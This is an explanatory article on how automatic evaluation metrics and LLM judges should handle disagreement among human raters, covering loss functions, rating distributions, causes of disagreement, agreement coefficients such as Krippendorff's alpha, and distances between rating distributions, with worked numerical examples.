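# Modelling the distribution of human rater preferences in automatic evaluation metrics

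## What should a metric predict when its raters disagree?

An automatic evaluation metric is a program that grades the output of other programs, such as machine translations, synthetic voice clips, news summaries or chatbot answers, usually with a number. For most of these tasks, no formula defines quality. The standard is human opinion, so researchers ask people to rate a sample of outputs and then build a metric that predicts ratings for outputs nobody has rated. But people often rate the same output differently, so the metric's designer has to decide what it should predict: the average rating, a particular person's rating, the whole distribution of ratings, or the rating of one expert the designer trusts more than the other raters.

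Automatic metrics exist because human evaluation is slow. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called it the gold standard but also "exceptionally slow and costly". For *GDPval*, a benchmark of office work such as slide decks and spreadsheets, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people from the relevant occupation compare finished pieces of work, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. With 220 tasks and nine comparisons per task, grading one AI model takes at least about two thousand hours of expert time. The same team built a faster and cheaper automated grader, but they do not consider it a full substitute for the experts.

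Older metrics don't use human ratings. BLEU, long the usual metric in machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, so it gives little credit to a good translation that uses different words. A learned metric is a model trained on human ratings to score new outputs. For example, the model in *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) turns the source sentence, the machine translation and the reference translation into three lists of numbers, combines them by multiplying and subtracting, and passes the result to a small network that outputs one quality score. Training adjusts the model to bring its scores as close as possible to the human ones.

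An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that an evaluator prompts or trains to rate or compare outputs. It may need only a written instruction to start, and no ratings. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts these instructions by the answer they call for: a score, a yes or no, a choice between two outputs, or a selection from several options.

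Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe automatic metrics as scalable but often biased, and would rather use them to reduce the number of human ratings than to replace human raters. Bias here means a systematic gap between the metric's score and the human score. Their notation gives each output exactly one human score, which is convenient and quite normal in the field. But if five people rate an output, there are five scores, and someone has to decide whether to combine them into one.

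### Same average, different opinions

An item is one thing that people judge, such as a translation, a speech clip or a pair of chatbot answers. A rater is a person who judges items, and the rater pool is the whole group from which an item's raters come. Usually only a handful of the pool judges a given item. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on learning from disagreement, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. One of the competition's datasets, on sarcasm, has a pool of 872 people but only four to six ratings from outside observers for each item.

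A pooled label replaces an item's several ratings with a single value, whether their mean, median or majority vote. The rating distribution keeps more information by recording the share of raters who gave the item each possible rating. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define both this distribution and the usual single label, the most frequent rating, and argue that reducing the distribution to that label discards information.

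Reducing ratings to a mean or median can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose five people rate two chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The first answer gets 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and the second gets 1, 1, 3, 5, 5. Both have a mean and median of 3, so a metric that predicted either label perfectly would score the two answers alike. Yet all five raters were indifferent to the first answer, while two thought the second was terrible, two thought it was excellent and one was in between. The rating distributions show this difference. Written as shares for the ratings 1 to 5, they are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.4). Majority voting does no better than the mean on the second answer, because 1 and 5 tie for first place and the tie-breaking rule decides which end of the scale becomes the label.

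A mean rating can hide disagreement between raters. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reproduces a tweet with a joke about Donald Trump, roughly that April Fools' Day is the one day of the year when fake news is acceptable. Six people rated it on a scale where 0 means not offensive, 1 means maybe and 2 means offensive. Three chose 0 and three chose 2, perhaps because some saw contempt and others saw political humour. The mean is 1, or "maybe offensive", which none of the six chose. Six raters who all chose 1 would have produced the same mean, but a moderator might well want to treat the two cases differently.

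### The loss function chooses the target

A learned metric gets its behaviour from a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each prediction by comparing it with the true rating. Training adjusts the metric's settings to minimise the average penalty. For a single item with a few ratings, such as 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, we can work out the result by hand.

If the penalty is squared error, a metric that outputs x has a total penalty of 3(x − 1)² + 2(x − 5)² over three ratings of 1 and two of 5. The slope is 10x − 26, which is zero at the mean, x = 2.6. No rater gave that score, and rounding it doesn't help because nobody gave a 2 or a 3.

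Under absolute error, the metric's total error is 3|x − 1| + 2|x − 5|. Between 1 and 5 this simplifies to x + 7, which rises with x because each step to the right moves away from three raters and towards only two. The error is therefore lowest at x = 1, the median. The best output would still be 1 if the two dissenters had given the item a 2 instead of a 5, because how far they sit above the majority doesn't affect the median. The averages per rating for a few candidate outputs are as follows.

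| Metric's output | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.40 | 1.60 |
| 2.6 | 3.84 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 9.60 | 2.40 |

Under log loss, the metric must instead assign a probability to each of the five ratings. The penalty for each rating a person gave is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to it. On this item the total is −3 log q₁ − 2 log q₅, where q₁ and q₅ are the probabilities of a 1 and a 5. Nobody gave a 2, 3 or 4, so the total is lowest when those ratings get zero probability and q₅ = 1 − q₁. Setting the derivative to zero gives 3/q₁ = 2/(1 − q₁), so q₁ = 0.6 and q₅ = 0.4, which are exactly the shares of raters who gave each rating. With natural logarithms, the average penalty at this point is 0.673. It rises to 0.693 if the metric splits the probability evenly between 1 and 5, and to 0.984 if it puts 0.9 on a 1 and 0.1 on a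 5. If it puts all the probability on a 1, the penalty is infinite, because two people gave a 5.

The same five ratings therefore yield 2.6, 1, or a 60–40 split, each optimal under a different loss. A designer who chooses a loss also chooses what the metric should predict, even if unintentionally.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the general result that, for forecasts of a single number, the mean of the forecaster's distribution minimises expected squared error and any median minimises expected absolute error. Gneiting argues that whoever asks for a forecast must therefore name in advance either the loss or the quantity wanted, because otherwise the request has no definite right answer. Metric designers can make the same mistake by training with squared error and then testing with absolute error. A metric that outputs 2.6 on the item above would then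 score worse than one that outputs 1, although it did what it was trained to do.

The matching idea for whole distributions is the proper scoring rule, which penalises probability forecasts so that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities. The rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend such rules both for grading forecasts and as loss functions for fitting models (they write the rules as rewards to maximise, which changes only the sign). Log loss is strictly proper, and minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, strictly proper rules target the whole distribution of an outcome, given what the model can observe, just as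 squared error targets its average. By this logic, the COMET model that Rei and colleagues trained with squared error is trained to predict the average human score for translations like the one it is scoring.

Squared error can also recover the share of raters who gave each rating, if the designer applies it to a yes-or-no event instead of a number on a scale. For example, suppose 40% of raters give a 5, which counts as a pass, and 60% give a 1, which counts as a fail. If the metric outputs a probability of passing, the average squared penalty, known as the Brier score, is smallest when that probability is 0.4.

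The other concerns the data. Log loss finds the 60–40 split only if all five ratings reach it. Suppose the designer first replaces them with the majority label, as many training sets do. The metric then sees a single 1, and the best it can do under log loss is to put all its probability there, so it learns certainty about an item on which two people in five took the opposite view. Squared error is more forgiving. The total penalty 3(x − 1)² + 2(x − 5)² can be rewritten as 5(x − 2.6)² + 19.2, and since the second part does not depend on x, a designer who averages the ratings before training gets the same answer as one who leaves them alone. (With several items this requires each to have the same number of ratings, or weights to make up for it.)

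An LLM judge that relies only on a prompt isn't trained on the raters' scores, so none of these losses applies to it. Its designer chooses the target later, when deciding which human judgement to check it against.

### Four targets

The loss determines whether a metric predicts a mean, a median or a distribution. Whose ratings to count and whether the metric's input identifies the rater are separate choices. Most existing designs combine these choices to predict one of four targets.

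The most common target is a single label pooled from all the ratings. For an item rated 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, the metric should output 2.6 if the designer pools by mean, or 1 if by median. Pooling is useful when someone needs one number per item, especially to rank whole systems by their average quality. Gao and colleagues, for instance, want to know the expected difference in human score between two translation systems. That difference is itself an average, so averaging each item's ratings first loses no information relevant to the comparison.

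A metric can instead predict each rater's score. An individual-rater model takes in the item along with the rater's identity, traits or past ratings, and on the same item it should output 1 for three of the people and 5 for the other two. The designer can keep squared error as the loss, because the change is in the model's input. One of the two tasks that Leonardelli and colleagues set their competitors has this form. Four people judged how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are paraphrases of each other, on a scale from −5 to 5, and they answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. Given this pair and the label A3, for the third person, a competing system should output 5. This target suits a designer who cares about particular people or groups, for example when a product adapts to each user or a platform needs to predict how the readers insulted by a comment would rate it.

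The competition's other task is to predict the rating distribution, and a model that outputs one is a distributional metric. For the alien questions, the correct distribution has a share of 0.25 at each of −3, −1, 4 and 5. The mean, 1.25, would suggest a weak paraphrase, a view that none of the four raters held. The distribution determines the mean and median, but not who gave which rating. Predictions for every member of the pool can be combined into a distribution. The distribution is the natural target when it is useful to know how raters are divided, for example to flag contested items for human review.

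A few ratings give a poor estimate of the rating distribution. If 60% of a large pool would give an item a 1 and the other 40% a 5, five raters drawn at random will have a majority for 5 about 32% of the time, and the observed shares will always be multiples of 0.2. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the shares from a handful of raters as an imperfect estimate of the true ones. Combining the ratings into a single value has the same problem, since in those same draws the majority label and the median are both 5, while for the full pool they are 1.

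The last target, the expert reference, replaces the spread of ratings with the judgment of one highly qualified person. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes a method in which a team building an AI product finds its "principal domain expert", such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents or a psychologist for a mental health assistant. The expert marks each output pass or fail and writes down why, and the team revises the LLM judge's prompt until its verdicts agree well enough with the expert's. This suits a team that needs one consistent standard and has somebody with the knowledge and authority to set it. However, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* warns that a judge based on a single expert will inherit that person's biases. If the expert sides with the two raters who gave a 5, then 5 is the correct answer for the item, and a metric that agrees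 with the other three is counted as wrong.

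## Why do raters disagree, and which disagreements are mistakes?

Raters disagree for at least five reasons: ambiguous items, unclear instructions, different values, different weights on the same criteria, and carelessness. Only carelessness is plainly a mistake. It is reasonable to count a dissenting rating as wrong if the rater misread the item or clicked the wrong button, but much less reasonable if the rater understood the item and had a good reason to answer differently.

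Many of the best-studied examples of rater disagreement come from natural language inference (NLI), although NLI labels aren't quality ratings. An NLI rater reads a short text, the premise, and decides whether a second statement, the hypothesis, is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

Raters sometimes disagree because the item is ambiguous. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters read a premise in which "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis that Tommy hurt his own head. Three chose entailment, but one of them also chose neutral because "his" might refer to another man. Naming the person who was hit would probably have resolved the disagreement.

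When instructions are unclear, raters can disagree because the answer options are hard to tell apart. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked raters which relation a sentence expressed between a drug and a disease that patients developed after taking it. Some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect". A cause must be sufficient to produce the disease, while a side effect need only be possible, but most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed. Longer instructions can make raters agree without improving the labels. One set of guidelines that Aroyo and Welty criticise told raters to treat geographic relations as permanent, so they had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital in a sentence about her getting away from it.

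Raters who agree on what a text says can still disagree because they judge it by different values. Aroyo and Welty imagine asking raters to mark mentions of terrorists in a sentence about Osama bin Laden funding fighters against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. They suggest that raters would have labelled him a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001. Values also differ between people at the same time, so two raters may disagree over whether a joke about a politician is offensive.

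Raters can also disagree because they weight the same criteria differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed seven people two answers to a question about which type of stand mixer to buy. One answer gave a short practical reason for the bowl-lift type, and the other recommended the tilting type with a story about wrists covered in buttercream. All seven found the first answer more concise and the second more vivid, but three preferred the first, three the second, and one abstained.

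Other disagreements come from carelessness. In another item that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used, the premise says that some people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, and the hypothesis says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One rater chose entailment and explained that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence is about a speaker's understanding, so the rater was probably thinking of another item.

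### Noise or information?

The traditional view is that disagreement is noise. Each item has one right label, raters see it imperfectly, and pooling cancels their errors. If there are two possible labels and each rater independently picks the right one 70% of the time, the majority of five raters is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of a hundred almost always. Researchers who take this view pool the labels or drop the items on which raters agree least. Pooling was still the most common approach when *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) reviewed the field. It remains common for LLM judges, which developers mostly check for agreement with mean ratings or majority labels, according to *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026).

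The calculation depends on there being a right label. Plank accepts that assumption for questions like whether a picture contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic. For cases where more than one answer is plausible, Plank proposes the term human label variation, because "disagreement" implies that the answers cannot all hold. The term excludes errors such as attention slips. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) are more critical. They reviewed research published at seven leading venues from 2020 to 2025 and describe a "consensus trap" in how researchers collect labels.

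Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement also carries useful information about an item. When a sentence stated that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, every rater chose the relation "treats". Another sentence said that antibiotics were in short supply during World War II, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Raters split between "treats" and "prevents" on that one. Aroyo and Welty take such a split as a sign that the sentence is a poor example of either relation, so they give it less weight in training and testing.

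In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that disagreement on NLI items very often persisted with more raters (50 per item) and with more context. This is good evidence against blaming disagreement on small samples, but it doesn't quite refute the noise view. In the calculation above, 30 of every 100 raters would still pick the wrong label, however many took part.

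### A hundred labels per item

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, two standard NLI datasets. They deliberately chose items whose five original labels had split three to two. The new labels changed the majority label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

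These rates apply to contested items, which the researchers chose from full sets of about 10,000 items. The changed labels make up only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets, although some of the items they didn't choose might have changed too. Three of their examples show how little we can learn from a three-to-two split.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Five original labels | Hundred new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
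| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

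The noise view explains the headphones and pistols examples well, since nearly all of a hundred people agree and the original majority was wrong. It explains the parachute example poorly, since adding raters only made it clearer that people are evenly divided. Chance can produce a false majority like the one for the headphones. If 7% of the pool would choose entailment, three or more of five raters will do so about 0.3% of the time, or for about 30 items in a set of 10,000. The wording of the task may also have mattered, because Nie and colleagues defined entailment as "definitely correct", and wearing headphones doesn't definitely mean that music is playing.

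Carelessness was a particular problem for this project because researchers usually detect it through low agreement and dilute it by majority vote, and here they wanted to measure the disagreement. Nie and colleagues instead tested their raters on easy items, for which more than 95% of an earlier group of 50 had chosen the same label. Newcomers had to get five out of five right, and about 40% failed. After a training round, one item in ten was a hidden test, and the researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these or missed four in a row. The remaining raters' accuracy settled at about 92%.

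Raters who slip on 8% of easy items might produce about eight stray labels in a hundred through carelessness, but not fifty. The disagreements were also repeatable. When a separate group of 100 people labelled 200 of the items from each dataset, their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The two groups' label distributions were also close, with average distances of 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. A uniform guess, with a third of the probability on each label, was 0.38 away from the first group's distributions for SNLI and 0.30 away for MNLI.

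Still, different groups of raters may split the same way because some raters in each group make the same mistake. If a sentence is hard to parse, a similar share of any large group may misread it.

### Asking raters for their reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from variation by asking raters to justify their labels. Their dataset, VariErr NLI, covers 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI items. The four raters were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. In the first round, each rater gave an item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 pairs of label and explanation. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

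A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejects their own explanation in the second round, and stays if even one of them still accepts theirs. The entailment label on the Jesuit item is an error, because the rater who wrote about the speaker later rejected that explanation (as did the other three). On the item about Tommy's head, entailment and neutral both stay, so the disagreement counts as variation. The fourth rater chose contradiction, reasoning that Tommy was upset and not hurt, but later withdrew it.

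The rule is based on whether raters are consistent with themselves, so a label stands if the rater who gave it still accepts their explanation for it, even if no other rater agrees. Counting each distinct label once per item, the four raters had given 878 labels across the 500 items, of which 129 (15%) were errors. Removing these errors raised agreement between raters from 0.35 to 0.50, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, and left an average of 1.5 distinct labels per item. Mistakes had therefore caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained without them.

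Treating minority labels as mistakes is a common shortcut, which the same data can test. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four raters had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. Rare labels are therefore worth checking, but deleting those hundred would also remove 58 that at least one rater still defended.

The rule can miss real errors, and it can also count valid labels as errors. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. A rater chose contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars, then rejected this explanation in the second round. The rule therefore counts the label as an error, although two of the other three raters accepted the explanation. The rater may have spotted a real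 mistake, or may have been swayed by the other raters' explanations that the text gives no maximum price. A rater may also reject an explanation because it is badly worded, even though the label is valid.

Self-checking can miss errors, because someone who misunderstands a word or an instruction may misunderstand it again a month later and approve the same mistake. Peer review would catch some of these cases. If at least two of the other three raters must accept an explanation for a label, the number of rejected labels rises from 129 to 236, or 27% of the labels. Changing only who does the checking therefore nearly doubles the amount of disagreement that looks like error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose self-checking as the stricter definition of an error. Neither method can detect a mistake that all four raters share.

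Explanations and second looks also take time. The first round took each rater about 26 hours and the second about 15, for only 500 items. Besides helping to find errors, the repeated judgements allow researchers to estimate how difficult each item is and how raters consistently differ from one another, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes.

### Same observations, different verdicts

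The stand-mixer question came from a small human study within *JudgeProfile*. Cao and colleagues showed seven people 21 pairs of responses on which LLM judges disagreed, plus two control pairs. Each person chose the better response overall, then compared the responses on two or three attributes, such as which was more specific or more humorous. For each question, the researchers compared the answers of every two raters who had both given a definite one. On the 21 disputed pairs, raters agreed in 57.6% of these comparisons (204 of 354) when choosing the better response overall, but in 92.8% (942 of 1,015) when judging single attributes.

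Different weights would explain the gap. Suppose a rater cares only about concision, with weight w, and vividness, with weight 1 − w. The concise mixer answer gains w for concision and loses 1 − w for vividness, a net of 2w − 1, so the rater prefers it when w is above one half. Two people with concision weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can agree on how concise and vivid both answers are and still prefer different ones. Neither has made a mistake, and showing them the answers again won't make them agree.

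Cao and colleagues have more direct evidence that LLM judges weight attributes differently. They collected verdicts from 21 judges on about 50,000 response pairs and estimated how much each attribute counted in each judge's choices. The estimated weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights stayed similar when estimated from separate halves of the data. When two judges could be compared on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. The researchers did not estimate weights for the seven people, so weighting is a plausible but unmeasured explanation of the gap for them.

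The human sample also can't show how common the pattern is. The researchers chose cases where LLM judges disagreed and the differences between responses were easy to inspect, which favours low overall agreement and high agreement on attributes. On the two control pairs the pattern reversed, with 100% agreement overall and 84.7% on attributes. The percentages also exclude abstentions, and answering the overall question first may have influenced the attribute answers. Many of the attributes were fairly easy to observe, and agreement might be lower on harder ones. When LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

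Raters can also disagree because a request is ambiguous. One user in the study asked a chatbot, "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" One response played along with the joke and the other corrected the arithmetic. All seven raters found the first response funnier, and the six who gave a definite answer found the second more rigorous. Overall, four preferred the joke, one preferred the correction and two abstained. Cao and colleagues suggest that the raters read the request differently, some as an invitation to play and others as a question that needed correcting, though the raters may instead have valued humour and rigour differently. If they did read the request differently, a line of context about what the user wanted might have settled the disagreement.

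## How is disagreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two people who label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and "request" for 50, and they disagree on the other 30, so they agree on 70%.

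Raters would agree on some items by chance. Two raters who picked labels at random would agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the other. If each rater randomly labels 95% of utterances "statement" and the rest "question", they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the utterances.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance with the formula κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ), where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, one rater labels 30% of the utterances "statement" and the other labels 40%. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the utterances. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35, so the raters achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

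### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

The basic form of kappa requires two raters who both judge every item, which is rare when a large pool of raters shares the work. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, judge ten items as 0 or 1. The table counts the items that received each pair of ratings.

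| | Owen gives 0 | Owen gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg gives 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg gives 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

Meg and Owen differ on 3 + 1 = 4 of the ten items, so Dₒ is 4/10 = 0.4. Their 20 ratings comprise 14 zeros and six ones. Dₑ is the chance that two of these ratings, drawn at random without replacement, differ, which is 2 × (14/20) × (6/19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, so their agreement on six of the ten items is barely better than chance.

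Kappa for the same table is 0.091. Kappa uses each rater's own proportions of zeros and ones, while alpha pools them, which by itself would lower the result to 0.048. Alpha still ends up slightly above kappa because it draws the second rating from the 19 left in the bag, and this correction for small samples raises the expected disagreement from 0.42 to 0.442. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes the two coefficients as equivalent for two raters with complete data, which this table contradicts.)

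On a numerical scale, alpha can weight each disagreement by the squared difference between the ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2. In a larger example with four raters, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.74 when he treats the values 1 to 5 as category names and 0.85 when he treats them as points on an evenly spaced scale, because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values. An item with only one rating is excluded from the calculation, since there is no other rating to compare it with.

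### High agreement, low alpha

Alpha can be close to zero even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters mark 100 chatbot answers as pass or fail and disagree on 10. Their percent agreement is 90% however they marked the other 90, but alpha depends heavily on how many of those 90 they passed.

| Set of answers | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Dₒ | Dₑ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
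| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.503 | 0.80 |
| Nearly all passes | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.095 | −0.05 |

In the second set, 190 of the 200 ratings are passes, so two ratings drawn at random would rarely differ. The ten disagreements are slightly more than chance would produce, so alpha is below zero.

Kappa behaves the same way, and this happens often in practice. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Almost every answer was "individual", and kappa was 0.04 despite 84% agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one rating scale on which raters gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

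Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1 for routine use. It has the same form as kappa, but for two labels its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of ratings that use one of them. Chance agreement therefore falls as the labels become more lopsided. For the set with nearly all passes, it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

Whether 0.89 is a better summary than −0.05 depends on what the ratings are for. The two raters never agreed on a fail, so the low alpha matters to anyone training a metric to catch bad answers. The 90% agreement is more useful for estimating how often a second rater would repeat the first one's verdict. A sensible compromise is to report percent agreement next to the coefficient, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, because in safety evaluation nearly every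 answer to some questions is "no".

A low alpha also doesn't show whether raters were careless or had real differences of opinion. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that agreement coefficients treat all variation as bad. James adds that not all researchers accept the usual cut-offs for calling agreement "moderate" or "substantial".

### Spread within a single item

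Alpha gives one number for a whole dataset, which can hide large differences between items. In part of MNLI, one of the NLI datasets behind ChaosNLI, Elangovan and colleagues found an alpha of 0.70 between human raters. All five raters agreed on 58% of the items, but on the 16% where fewer than four agreed, alpha was 0.04.

Researchers find contested items by measuring the spread of each item's ratings. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a rating from the mean, and the range is the highest rating minus the lowest. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of raters who gave each rating. It is zero if everyone agrees and largest if all possible ratings are equally common. The majority share is the share of raters who gave the most common rating. Here are all four measures for four items, each with ten ratings from 1 to 5.

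| Ratings | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) | Range | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps: five 1s, five 5s | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 50% |
| Even scatter: two of each rating | 1.41 | 2.32 | 4 | 20% |
| Neighbours: five 2s, five 3s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 50% |
| One dissenter: nine 1s, one 5 | 1.20 | 0.47 | 4 | 90% |

The range is 4 for three very different items, and a single careless click can produce that value. Entropy and majority share ignore the order of the scale, so they don't distinguish two opposed camps from raters who are split between a 2 and a 3. Entropy is also much higher for evenly scattered ratings than for two opposed camps, while the standard deviation is higher for the two camps because it increases with distance from the mean.

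The standard deviation can be the same for different patterns of disagreement. The ratings 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 have a standard deviation of 1.20, as do nine 1s and a 5, although opinion is broadly spread in the first set and only one person disagrees in the second. For ordered scales, Elangovan and colleagues replace the majority share with the share of raters who match the median. On the item with two camps, the median is 3, which nobody chose, so this share is zero.

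Entropy and standard deviation together distinguish all four items in the table. But on a five-point scale the full rating distribution is only five numbers, so a researcher can keep that instead.

### Distances between distributions

Comparing a predicted rating distribution with the raters' own, or one group of raters with another, requires a distance between distributions. The Manhattan distance sums the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares for each rating. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no rating in common.

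The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the scale into account. It is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. On a scale with steps of 1, it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets' running totals, counted from the bottom of the scale. For example, on a five-point scale, the running totals are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 if everyone gives a 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 if everyone gives a 5, so the distance between them is 4.

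Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how badly a distribution q describes ratings that follow p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if q assigns zero probability to a rating that somebody gave. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by averaging p and q into a midpoint distribution and taking the mean of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from it. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. Some researchers use its square root.

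| Change | Manhattan | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings move from 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All ratings move from 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The same thing happens with less extreme distributions. In an item from the sarcasm dataset that Leonardelli and colleagues used, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four observers rated the sarcasm of this reply as 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. Suppose one metric predicts a 4 in place of the 3, and another predicts a 6. Both predicted distributions have a Manhattan distance of 0.5 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.25 from the observers' distribution. The Wasserstein distance better reflects how wrong each metric is, at 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

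Leonardelli and colleagues used Wasserstein distance for their two datasets with ordered scales and Manhattan distance for the two with unordered labels. Wasserstein distance assumes that every step on the scale is equally large, but raters may not see the steps that way. Using it for labels such as entailment, neutral and contradiction would require deciding how far apart the labels are.

Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, which is log loss averaged over an item's raters. The organisers dropped it after Rizzi and colleagues (2024) showed that it has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances are better suited to tasks with two labels. Rizzi and colleagues also found that all the measures they studied are limited in how fairly they compare predictions when there are more than two labels.

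When raters disagree, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy above zero. If raters split 50–50 on an item and the metric predicts exactly that, the cross-entropy with natural logarithms is 0.693. If they split 90–10 and the metric predicts 70–30, it is 0.441. The wrong prediction gets the better, lower score because raters disagree less on that item. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so one overconfident prediction can dominate the average for a whole dataset.

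These objections matter less when researchers compare two metrics on the same items. Subtracting the entropy of the raters' distribution from cross-entropy leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. That entropy is the same for both metrics, so subtracting it doesn't change the difference between their scores. Cross-entropy is misleading mainly when it is used as an absolute score or compared across datasets with different amounts of disagreement. It remains a standard loss for training, since log loss is a proper scoring rule.

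### The error from having few raters

All these measures depend on which members of the pool happened to judge the item. Suppose 60% of the pool would say yes to an item. Among n raters drawn at random, the share who say yes has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is roughly how far it typically falls from 0.6. The standard error is 0.22 with five raters and 0.05 with 100, and halving it takes four times as many raters.

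If the population of raters splits 60–40 on an item, five randomly chosen raters will all give the same answer about 9% of the time, and the item will look uncontested. Small samples also understate disagreement on average. The entropy of a 60–40 split is 0.97 bits, but samples of five raters have an average entropy of only 0.80 bits.

Sampling error also makes good metrics look worse. If the true split in preferences is 60–40, a metric that predicts it exactly will still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the observed shares of five raters, and about 0.08 from those of 100. A distance of 0.33 might therefore come from a poor metric or from a perfect one tested against too few raters.

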